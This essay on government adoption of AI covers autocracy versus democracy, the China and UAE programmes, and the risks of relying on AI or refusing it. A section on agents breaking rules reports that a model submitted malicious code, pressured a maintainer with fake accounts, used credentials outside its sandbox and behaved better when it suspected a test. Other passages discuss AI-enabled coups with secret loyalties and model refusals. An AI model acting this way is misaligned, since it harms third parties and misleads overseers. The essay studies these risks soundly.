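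Crises can remove vetoes quickly. Pahlka doubts that the US Digital Service would exist if HealthCare.gov, the government's health insurance website, had not failed at its launch in 2013, and war sped up drone approvals in Ukraine. But a crisis is not always enough. In 2026 Pahlka was still describing New Jersey's 7,119 pages of unemployment insurance rules as active. Legislators there were angry about the backlog of claims, but they had no shorter set of rules to vote on. An agency that had used AI to draft one beforehand would be better placed in the next crisis.

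Calling something a crisis may not be enough to persuade the public. Half of the participants in the German wind-power experiment also read a statement by the economy minister that energy was being used as a weapon. The statement made no significant difference to how legitimate they found either process. Many Germans already saw energy as a security matter that summer, which may have hidden an effect.

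AI might also help opponents find terms they can all accept. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Science* on experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Small groups gave their opinions on political questions, and a language model wrote a statement meant to win the whole group's support, then revised it after their criticism. Participants preferred the model's statements 56% of the time to those written by other participants acting as mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The result does not show that AI would do better than a professional mediator.

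Most political decisions leave someone on the losing side. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) studied losers' consent, the willingness of people who did not get their way to accept the outcome as fair. An AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences of policy issues, and an interactive display showed those experiences beside the predicted support for each policy. In a randomized experiment, all 181 participants saw a decision that went against their own preference. Those who had used the display considered the decision more legitimate and understood the other side better.

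In both experiments, people were discussing policies that would not hurt them. A union whose members would lose their jobs to AI claims agents may understand the agency's reasons and still go to court. The agency would need to offer something, such as retraining or a promise of no layoffs, and either would reduce the savings that made the agents attractive.

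## Autocracies and democracies compared

Congress, a court or a union can stop an American agency's plan. A ruler who needs nobody's agreement could order an end to much of the waiting. In the forty-month project, removing 14 months of approvals and reviews cut the time with fast AI from 18.4 months to 4.4, so a government that could do this everywhere would gain far more from AI than one that has to negotiate. Scholars disagree about whether autocracies have this advantage in practice.

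### Why an autocracy might be faster

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that policy is harder to change when a country has more veto players and their views are further apart. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement a change requires. The disability agency's plan needed five bodies to agree, each 80% likely to do so, which gave it about a one-in-three chance. With only two such bodies, the chance would be 64%.

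Weak courts remove another source of delay in autocracies. American judges blocked DOGE from accessing Social Security records for 11 weeks in 2025, whereas Chinese courts do not strike down Communist Party policy.

Central planners failed in the twentieth century partly because no single office could process all the information it needed. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI could reverse this, because it works better with more data and a government that ignores privacy can pool everyone's records. A claims agent would benefit from having tax, hospital and earnings records in one place.

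The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested part of this case in *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of facial recognition in China. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and unrest later fell where they had bought it. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new software, including products for private customers. So an autocracy can absorb AI quickly when its own survival is at stake, but its ruler has less reason to speed up disability claims.

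A democracy also does not necessarily have more vetoes than an autocracy. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually change benefits law in one session, as one did when it let computers decide claims. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, who studied Chinese energy policy in the 1980s, found that ministries and provinces of similar rank could not give one another orders and had to bargain for years.

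### Why it might be slower

Autocrats have trouble finding out what is happening because the more power a ruler has over people, the more reason they have to tell him what he wants to hear. Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). Luis Martínez (2022) estimated the effect on economic statistics by comparing official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night, and concluded that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. A ruler who orders his ministries to adopt AI will get reports that they have adopted it, and may not know which are true.

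Internal messages that Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen (2018) obtained from a Chinese monitoring office show how such reports go wrong. The office passed citizens' online complaints up to senior officials but systematically left out accusations of corruption against local officials and their associates. An AI system that read the complaints directly could get around the office, if local officials let it run. In 2019 the South China Morning Post reported that Zero Trust, a Chinese system that searched more than 150 government databases for signs of corruption, had caught 8,721 officials. It ran in only about 1% of the country's administrative area, and several local governments had switched it off. This is one newspaper's account, but the shutdowns are what one would expect from officials who lose from transparency. Albania's difficulties show that elected governments have such officials too.

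Repression also damages the data that AI learns from. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that AI could reinforce autocrats' mistaken beliefs. Farrell later conceded in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Crooked Timber, 2023) that such essays make "plausibility claims", and pointed to the political scientist Eddie Yang, who had tested a similar idea.

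People who fear punishment avoid saying what they think, so a system trained on their posts has few examples of real dissent. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". Yang's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports an experiment with data on Chinese censorship. The AI censor was less accurate where past censorship had been heavier, and its accuracy fell further in crises, when people said what they really thought. More data of the same kind did not easily fix this. Carnegie Endowment (2026) acknowledges that AI has sped up censorship on Chinese platforms such as WeChat and Weibo, but describes the same limit.

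The main objection to Yang's argument comes from his own work. Data from the free world improved the censor, and in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* Yang and Roberts warn that data from democracies is useful to repressive governments. Large language models learn from text written all over the world, so what people in one country leave unsaid should affect them less than it affects a censor trained only on Chinese posts. Such silence also matters less for routine office work. People have little reason to hide their address from a permit office, although they might not report that an official asked for a bribe.

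Rulers may also be wary of capable subordinates. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2011) showed in a formal model that a weak dictator may prefer a loyal but less able minister, because an able one can better judge when a plot would succeed. The analogy to AI is loose because a model does not seek power, but whoever controls it might. Rulers' fear of what a model may tell the public also adds work to adopting AI. Chinese government departments must use registered models for common tasks and set rules for the questions those models refuse to answer.

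Helen Milner (2006) studied most of the world's countries and found that the internet spread faster in democracies than in autocracies in the 1990s, even after allowing for wealth. She attributed this to autocrats who saw it as a threat. The same pattern may not hold for governments' own use of AI, because her study measured use by whole populations, and a ruler who fears an open internet may welcome AI that only officials can use.

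### Targets and cautions in China

In August 2025 China's State Council, its cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan covering the economy, public services and government. The plan calls for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It does not define the rate precisely, so a local official could report a high figure without changing much.

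Local governments in China have already started using AI. *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, from the state research institute CAICT, lists more than 50 large models that Chinese companies developed and provincial and local governments deployed, often to detect social disturbances early. Within weeks of DeepSeek releasing its R1 model in January 2025, districts and cities announced that they had installed it. That February, Shenzhen's Futian district presented 70 "digital employees" and said they cut document-checking time by 90%.

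Chinese local governments installed DeepSeek's R1 faster than the Pentagon added ChatGPT to its portal, which took almost nine months. But DeepSeek had published R1's weights, so any office with enough computing power, including in a democracy, could run the model on its own network without negotiating a contract with its maker. Chinese officials also had a political reason to hurry, since DeepSeek's founder had just attended a televised meeting with President Xi Jinping. Installing a chatbot does not change how an office works, and American agencies have rolled out chatbots quickly too.

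The central government seems to have worried about projects of this kind. In October 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the national planning commission issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, which require departments to keep large models in a "supportive" role. Most of the 13 suggested uses assist staff, for example by drafting documents, filling in forms in advance or recommending how to handle a case. When models serve the public or businesses, departments must have a process for reviewing content. Manual review is one of the listed measures, along with automated risk controls and comparing several models' answers.

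The guidelines also warn against "digital formalism". In Chinese politics, formalism means going through the motions to satisfy superiors. Their examples include blindly chasing technological leadership, building redundant systems and forcing staff to use them. Counties and lower levels should in principle share the models and computing power of the government above them instead of building their own, and provinces should keep a single register of what exists. Beijing would hardly need such rules if its officials adopted AI only where it was useful, so the power to order adoption apparently produced a good deal of waste as well as speed.

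Parts of the guidelines would shorten the absorption lag by having departments update their models routinely, reuse what other jurisdictions have built, and consider paying suppliers by use. American agencies are trying similar reforms, but a Chinese province can impose a shared platform on its cities, while GSA mostly has to persuade agencies to order from its agreements. Other parts would slow absorption, including tests before launch, regular audits of logs, and a ban on putting classified information into unclassified models.

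The guidelines encourage experiments with AI agents, which is in some tension with AI's supportive role. CAICT (2025), in a report on government agents written with Peking University, defines them as systems that can make decisions independently and carry out tasks, and says they are moving from proof of concept toward large-scale use. Some of the projects are still plans. The Shenzhen Municipal Government lists an assistant to advise about 500,000 people involved in labor disputes, and says the benefits will come once the system is built.

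Results are much harder to find than plans. No public audit from 2026 appears to show how many of the Chinese government's AI models its staff use routinely, or how often those models are wrong. The American inventory is flawed, but journalists could ask NASA why its entries had jumped from 18 to 425 and get an honest answer. China's leaders may have better figures than the public, though Pan and Chen's messages give reason to doubt it.

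### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates is a federation of seven monarchies whose parliament only advises. In April 2026 its government promised to move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the prime minister said that AI could now run a series of actions "without human intervention", and that ministers would be assessed partly on how quickly they adopted it.

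The UAE government planned to train 80,000 federal employees to use AI agents. But the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* reports that each minister or agency head leads the team that sets that body's targets and indicators, so the people whom the prime minister will judge on speed help choose how he measures it. Two bodies at the center of government, the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court, promised 75% AI agent deployment instead of 50%, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*.

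A ministry could easily meet a target of this kind without changing much of its work. Suppose it offers 100 services, and ten of them account for 90% of its cases. It could convert 50 of the other 90 services and reach 50%, but change how it handles fewer than 6% of its cases. The government also wants to improve the quality and accuracy of its work by 90%, according to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026). An office that already decides 95% of cases correctly cannot become 90% more accurate, although it could cut its errors by 90%, from 5% to 0.5%.

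The UAE government has been more cautious than its April announcement suggested. At a national retreat, it launched its first four agents, which are for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes them mostly as helping staff. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that by August an official was using the slogan "Human leads, AI enables".

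The UAE Cabinet approved its full strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on November 25, seven months into the two-year period, and the first 17 suppliers joined two days later. This was fast for a decision of its scope, since the US General Services Administration took about eight months, with public comment, to produce a contract clause for AI. A single assistant for government services, Mira, is due in March 2027. Sky News Arabia (2026) reports that the Cabinet intends Mira to be the exclusive platform for federal services. Few elected governments could impose that on their agencies.

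### What the work-permit figures measure

The program's first large test is a system that has assessed foreign workers applying for permits since May 2026. It rates their skills, education, experience and knowledge, according to *UAE to use AI, robotics to screen work permit applicants from May* (Khaleej Times, 2026), which gave no processing times. *The Agentic State* (Katja Forbes, 2026), a newsletter essay about selling to governments that buy through AI, claims that the system cut processing from ten days to under 48 hours. Forbes named no source and wrote the essay three days after the launch, when very few 48-hour cases could have been completed. No official figure appears to confirm the claim.

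An official ten-day figure exists for a different service, the UAE labor ministry's quotas on how many work permits a company may obtain. The ministry uses AI to set these quotas, and it says that requests for extra quota now take one second instead of ten days if they need no human (MoHRE, 2025). From February to October 2025, the system handled about 175,000 of 310,000 requests that way. If each of the rest still took ten days, the average wait fell to about 4.4 days, a little less than half of what it was. The software approves some requests and sends the harder ones to a committee.

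The ministry's other claims are difficult to check. In February 2026, before the new system started, MoHRE (2026) reported a 95% cut in the time to process work permits, without explaining how it had measured this. It also attributed more than 11 million automated transactions to an AI agent that checks documents, though two months earlier it had attributed more than 11 million to the quota system. In October, five months after the launch, an Arabic news report by Shaheen (2026) repeated both figures, although they describe the older systems. Al Bayan (2026) reports about 16 million digital transactions in the first half of the year, but a digital transaction need not involve AI.

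Even a sound measurement of the new system would need the right baseline, because MoHRE (2025) announced that an agent called Eye was already checking applicants' photos, passports and certificates in October 2025. Evaluators would also need to know how many people the system wrongly refuses and whether they can challenge the result.

The clearest gain came from simplification. According to the UAE Government's *Work permits* page, a program called the Work Bundle merged five platforms into one and eight services into one. It cut the number of steps for applicants from 15 to five, documents from 16 to five, and visits from seven to two. Processing time fell from 30 working days to five. These figures are also official, but a sixfold gain is plausible when a government drops most of the steps. As with FedRAMP's backlog, much of the improvement came from changing the procedure. The UAE could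 do this quickly partly because one Cabinet controls all the ministries involved, and partly because those ministries had been connecting their databases for years.

### Six countries and too many differences

The UAE and China differ from the democracies in much more than politics. The table gives rounded figures for population and income per person in 2024.

| Country | Political system | People | Income per person | Digital identity | An example of AI in government |
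|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Democracy | 1.4 million | $30,000 | Since 2002 | Linked assistants at more than 18 public bodies |
| Ukraine | Democracy under martial law | Over 30 million | $5,000 | Diia app since 2020 | Income certificates issued by an assistant |
| Singapore | Elections, with one party in power since 1959 | 6 million | $90,000 | Since 2003 | A chatbot for civil servants |
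| United States | Democracy | 340 million | $85,000 | No national system | Chatbots for staff at most large agencies |
| UAE | Monarchies | 11 million | $50,000 | Since 2018 | Automatic approval of some permit quotas |
| China | One-party state | 1.4 billion | $13,000 | National online ID since 2025 | Local chatbots and document tools |

Size and digital identity explain these examples at least as well as regime type. Estonia and the UAE have opposite political systems, but both are small and could identify their residents online before AI agents existed. Bürokratt, Estonia's network of assistants, depends on registers that the country connected more than 20 years ago. According to the UAE's announcement, its program builds on 20 years of digital government. The United States and China also have opposite systems, but both have many pilots across many layers of government and little proof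 that offices have reorganized their work around agents.

Ukraine is at war and much poorer than the other countries compared here, yet one of its AI assistants completes a service without an official's involvement. Money therefore cannot be the main explanation for its progress. The war removed some of the usual obstacles, as it did for drones, but the Diia app was already in place before the full-scale invasion.

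Singapore is hard to classify as an autocracy or a democracy because it holds contested elections that one party always wins. Few people or institutions can block its government's decisions, but it also recruits strong administrators and employs many engineers in one agency, GovTech, while American agencies rely on contractors for most IT work. Any of these could explain why Singapore moves quickly. Even with few vetoes, its government has not let AI agents decide alone, since its January 2026 framework keeps people accountable for what the agents do.

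Choosing the UAE as the example of autocracy also biases the comparison. Many autocracies are poor and badly run, and few people write about their AI programs. Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira (2002) found that economic growth varies more among less democratic countries than among democratic ones, with more of both the best and the worst performers. If absorbing AI follows the same pattern, the fastest states could be autocracies even if the average autocracy is slower than the average democracy.

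A fair comparison would use one task, such as renewing a work permit, and one definition of the lag. The lag could be the time from the day a model became available until the state used it, or an equally good one, for half of all such cases. Outside auditors would have to check a sample of files, since officials' own reports are unreliable. The release of DeepSeek's R1 is a convenient starting date because every government could download the model that day, regardless of its access to the developer.

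Researchers could match countries on their pre-2022 population, income, digital identity and civil service skills, so that the main remaining difference was regime type. They would also need to subtract any advantage that autocracies already had with older technology. Suppose democracies took 30 months to bring online tax filing into routine use and autocracies took 24, while democracies took 20 months to do the same with AI agents and autocracies took 11. The autocracies' lead would have grown from six months to nine, and only the extra three months would suggest that AI suits autocracy in particular.

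It is hard to find enough autocracies to match with comparable democracies, because very few are both rich and well administered, and most of those are small Gulf monarchies that resemble one another. Comparing regions within one country would help, because they share a language and much of their law. American states differ in how many bodies must approve a new system, and Chinese provinces differ in how heavily they censor. If American states with fewer approving bodies brought the same claims agent into service sooner, that would be evidence about the effect of vetoes, separate from the effect of autocracy.

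## Risks of handing state functions to AI, and of refusing to

A government that absorbs AI quickly can also do more harm with it. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) starts from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's 2019 idea that free societies live in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Outside the corridor are the "despotic Leviathan", a state that nobody can restrain, and the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern. Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue that very capable AI could push a country toward either one, by giving officials far better surveillance or by making private groups so powerful that the state loses its authority over them.

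The corridor is a metaphor, and nobody can measure how close a country is to either side, but it shows why keeping AI out of government is not automatically the safe choice. Better software also does not always make a state more powerful. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation in which a model identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no procedure for acting on the warnings.

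### Orders that no official can refuse

Governments rely on people to carry out orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In 1972 President Nixon's counsel gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred supporters of Nixon's election opponent to investigate. Walters locked the list in his safe instead. In August 1991 Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup they were supposed to support collapsed within days. If AI agents had chosen whom to audit in 1972, the White House would have needed the cooperation of only the people who wrote the agents' instructions.

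Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine how a small group could seize power using AI that surpasses the best human experts in planning, persuasion, weapons design and cyberattacks. AI systems that replace soldiers and officials might be loyal to one leader. A developer might build in a secret loyalty that testers fail to find. Or a few people might keep the AI that is best in these fields for themselves. Davidson and colleagues consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely plotters, and think a coup could happen even in an established democracy. No one is known to have attempted such a coup.

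Losing officials who might refuse orders matters even with weaker AI. Suppose each official who handles an illegal order has a 1% chance of exposing it. If 1,000 officials handle it, exposure is practically certain. If five people manage AI agents that do the same work, the chance is about 5%. The first estimate of near-certainty is too optimistic, because real officials do not act independently and fear can silence a whole office. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, ran for years despite a warning from government lawyers.

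AI could also make abuse harder. Software can record every instruction, while a phone call to a loyal subordinate may leave no record, and a developer can train a model to refuse plainly illegal orders. But someone has to decide what the model refuses. If the developer decides, a private company can obstruct an elected government. If the president decides, the refusals offer little protection against presidential abuse. Legislators could write the limits into law and let courts enforce them.

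Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Sharing access seems the most practical, since Congress and the courts could then use the same tools to examine the executive's actions. Audits for secret loyalties are harder, because a hidden loyalty might affect a model's behavior only in a rare situation that the auditors never think to test.

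### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their governments without anyone plotting to take it. States serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, fight wars and carry out policy. If AI can fill those roles, a government loses less by ignoring its citizens. People can lose influence over the economy and culture in the same way, and each loss makes the others worse. For example, a company that earns its money without human workers can spend some of it on lobbying for rules that suit it.

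More than four fifths of US federal revenue comes from taxes on individuals' incomes and payrolls, so the American government still depends heavily on people having jobs. Countries that live on oil show what can happen when a state does not need its people's work, and many of them are autocracies. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

Pensioners are a good counterexample to the argument that states treat people well because they need their work and military service. They do little paid work and fight no wars, yet governments treat them generously because they vote. But they vote in countries that still need millions of younger workers and soldiers, so this does not prove that votes would be enough if the state needed no workers or soldiers. US agencies were far from that point in 2026, when most of their listed AI uses were still at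 the pilot stage or earlier.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes a loss of control inside the government itself. Chinese emperors had the final say but could not read every report, so real power tended to pass to whoever sorted and drafted the documents. Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders. The eunuchs gradually began choosing which reports the emperor saw first, and eventually had more power than the chancellor. Under the Ming, secretaries drafted replies for the emperor to approve.

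AI systems increasingly search records for officials, rank what they find and write the draft. Human review is often weak, but Niu's argument applies even to a careful reviewer. An examiner who reads every page of a claim will still miss a doctor's letter that the AI left out of the file.

Niu tested one implication of this idea, that a more digital government might have fewer visible AI failures without being any safer. For each year from 2016 to 2024, Niu checked whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, recorded any incident in each of ten rich democracies. Niu then compared the results with the United Nations' score for each country's online services the year before, allowing for fixed differences between countries and a general trend over time.

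When a country's score rose by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of any recorded incident fell by about ten percentage points. The estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. A second method gave a statistically significant result in the same direction, but could use only six of the countries. The score had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per person.

Niu acknowledges that this cannot distinguish a state with fewer incidents from one where fewer are reported. The database also covers AI incidents of all kinds, so a self-driving car crash could count as much as a wrongful benefits decision. The UN publishes its scores only every two years, so the 80 observations in the analysis are not all independent. And a government can have a good tax website without AI shaping what ministers read. The historical cases are more persuasive. Australia and the Netherlands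 both had highly digital governments, and both wrongly accused people for years before the public understood what was happening.

Niu's most useful proposal is to record what an AI system leaves out. Each disability claim could come with a list of the documents the system found but did not use, and why. If the agency denies 4,000 claims a month and an examiner spends ten minutes on each list, reviewing them takes about 670 hours a month, or a little over four full-time staff. Niu would also make officials look at the evidence before they can approve a high-stakes decision, require a written counterargument, and let an independent safety team block a release. Niu accepts that all of these measures slow the work down, because they keep people in control.

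### Agents that break the rules

An agent may also do things that nobody in the government wants. During a July 2026 cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

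The institute replayed the scenario and published the results in October. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. An agency therefore can't rely on an agent's good answers about ethics, or on a written instruction, to prevent harm. If a claims agent must never change earnings records, the agency should give it read-only access to them.

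Later Claude models did much better. In November, Help Net Security reported on tests that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

The testers chose scenarios likely to lead the model to break rules, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. If one disability claim in 1,000 presented a similar situation, an agency that decides 120,000 claims a year would face 120 such cases. A model that broke the rules in 39% of them would do so about 47 times a year, and one that broke them in 3.1% would do so about four times. That is a large improvement, but four violations could still be serious if one exposed every claimant's medical history.

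The newer models may also have behaved better partly because they suspected a test. The UK institute reported in December that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If suspicion improves behavior, tests before launch will make an agent look safer than it is in service. Agencies would need to keep checking real cases after launch and limit what an agent can access, as they do with new employees. Human officials also snoop in records and take bribes, but one clerk's dishonesty does not mean that every other clerk would do the same in that situation. An agency running thousands of copies of one model has reason to worry that they would.

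### Losing a supplier

A government can also lose access to a model through a dispute with its maker. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to drop those two as well. Otherwise he would declare it a security risk or compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry.

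The US government was able to drop Anthropic as a supplier much faster than it had approved it. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting the company before clearing it for top-secret work. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, though agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase them out. GSA removed the company's models from its USAi platform that day, and the federal personnel agency blocked access to Claude. State Department staff received an internal message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

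Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon argued in part that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By August nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the company's restrictions existed only in its contracts. Judge Rita Lin ruled that month that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. She struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban.

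In September a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the court to grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

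The appeals court's concern can be valid even if the maker has no off switch, because training can make a model refuse a task. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A disability agency could have similar trouble with medical records that describe drug use or self-harm, although it could find most such refusals by testing the model on old files. The Pentagon also objected that, by its account, Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if officials called the company in real time. A commander would understandably reject that arrangement.

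The government can also cut off a model that agencies and the public still want. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone, so American customers lost access too. Access returned on July 1.

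The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes that older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. It also writes that, according to Anthropic, the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, which the company considered a narrow problem. The government had not published its order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

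If the disability agency had depended on one of the withdrawn models and had let its examiners go, about 6,300 claims would have piled up in those 19 days. Switching to an older model that the agency had already tested would have avoided most of the delay. Foreign governments have a harder problem, because an American official can end their access and their citizens can't vote in American elections. They could run an open-weight model on their own computers, where nobody could withdraw it, but the best of these are some months behind the leading models.

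The Pentagon responded by adding suppliers. On May 1 it increased the number of companies allowed to provide leading AI models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. That makes losing any one of them less damaging. But Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, requires the department to end contracts with companies that limit how it uses their technology. Kane and Chaudhry see problems in letting companies make such policy decisions, but they worry that the rule rewards suppliers with the fewest constraints while the Pentagon lacks the means to test their products itself. The rule also weakens one of the benefits that Davidson and his coauthors want from having several suppliers, because eight companies that have all agreed not to restrict how their models are used offer little protection against an abusive order.

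### One fault in many offices

Many governments, including those of China and the United Arab Emirates, are moving toward shared AI platforms because they are cheaper and easier to keep up to date. But one fault in a shared platform can affect all its users at once.

Suppose 20 state benefits offices each use a different AI system, and each system has a 5% chance per year of developing a serious fault. If the faults are unrelated, an average of one office fails each year, and the others can help or serve as a comparison. If all 20 use the same system, the average is the same, but all 20 fail together about once every 20 years. Claimants could not then get a correct decision by moving to another state, and the mistake might survive an appeal if the hearing office used the same model to summarize files. A hidden instruction that worked on one office's agent would also work on the rest.

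But twenty offices that share a system can pay for much better testing together than separately, and one correction fixes all of them. That could easily reduce the 5% to 1%. Using several companies' models would help only in part, because their mistakes overlap. A reasonable compromise is to share the platform but keep a second model and some trained examiners in reserve, and have them decide a small sample of claims all year so that someone notices when the main system goes wrong.

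### The danger of staying behind

Refusing AI avoids many of these problems but creates others. Lizka Vaintrob describes the main ones in a 2025 Forethought paper on the AI adoption gap. As companies use more capable AI, they will act faster and in more complicated ways than regulators can follow. A government without good tools might miss dangerous conduct by an AI company, or fail to help when automation disrupts the economy. Companies could also use AI to lobby so effectively that the government cannot counter them. A state in this position is on the absent side of the narrow corridor, with legal powers it cannot use.

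Uneven adoption of AI within a government is dangerous too. Vaintrob notes that the Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. If the military and the president's staff have excellent AI while congressional committees, courts and inspectors general have little, those institutions will fall behind the executive they are meant to check. Refusing to use AI in them would therefore make a coup easier.

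The US government's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard it can be to refuse AI. When Trump banned the company's products in February, he wrote, "We don't need it, we don't want it". On April 7 Anthropic announced it would make its new Mythos model available for defensive cybersecurity. Within weeks, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it, according to news reports cited by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. An agency that must protect its computers cannot easily do without a tool that finds their weaknesses, particularly if attackers will soon have similar tools.

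Vaintrob wants people to prepare for "state capacity collapse", a scenario in which the US government fails to adopt AI steadily and becomes largely ineffective. She suggests building private or foreign substitutes for its most important functions in advance, and working directly with AI companies on voluntary safety measures. These steps might be better than nothing, but a private substitute for a regulator isn't accountable to voters, so it could make the loss of democratic control permanent.

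In the second scenario, the government adopts AI slowly until a crisis, then rushes. A foreign power might break into federal systems, or a terrorist attack might succeed because an agency was slow. Officials would then skip tests, even though the AI would be more powerful by then and perhaps sold by fewer companies. Vaintrob suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts whom agencies could borrow, and a short list of safeguards that are easy to follow under pressure. She warns that agencies will drop burdensome safeguards in a crisis, when they need them most. This scenario already looks somewhat like the Pentagon's wartime expansion from one supplier to eight without a matching increase in its ability to test them.

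Some readers objected that officials who depend on AI will hesitate to regulate the companies that supply it, much as agencies find it hard to stop using Microsoft Office. Another objection was that the United States lacks good AI regulation because politicians do not want it, which better software would not change. Vaintrob replies that a government needs both the will and the competence to regulate, and that without AI much of the job will fall to private companies anyway. She also thinks a government with its own experts and several suppliers is less dependent than one that has neither and must buy in a hurry.

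In 2026 the government was twice willing to cut off a major supplier while agencies were using its models, which supports her on one point. But neither episode involved the kind of regulation the critics have in mind. The February ban came from a dispute about what the military could do with Claude, and the June order was about foreigners' access. A better test, which no government has yet faced, would be whether one that relies on agents to pay benefits would enforce a safety law that took those agents out of service for six months.

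Readers also objected that Vaintrob gives no evidence that gradual adoption is safer than rapid adoption. A simple calculation supports her, at least for benefits. Suppose a new claims agent wrongly denies one applicant in 50, and the agency takes three months to notice. If the agent handles 5% of the 10,000 monthly claims during that time, it wrongly denies 30 people. If it handles all of them, it wrongly denies 600. Gradual adoption loses this advantage if nobody checks the first 500 claims a month, or if the agency later replaces the version it tested with a new one and puts that straight into full use.
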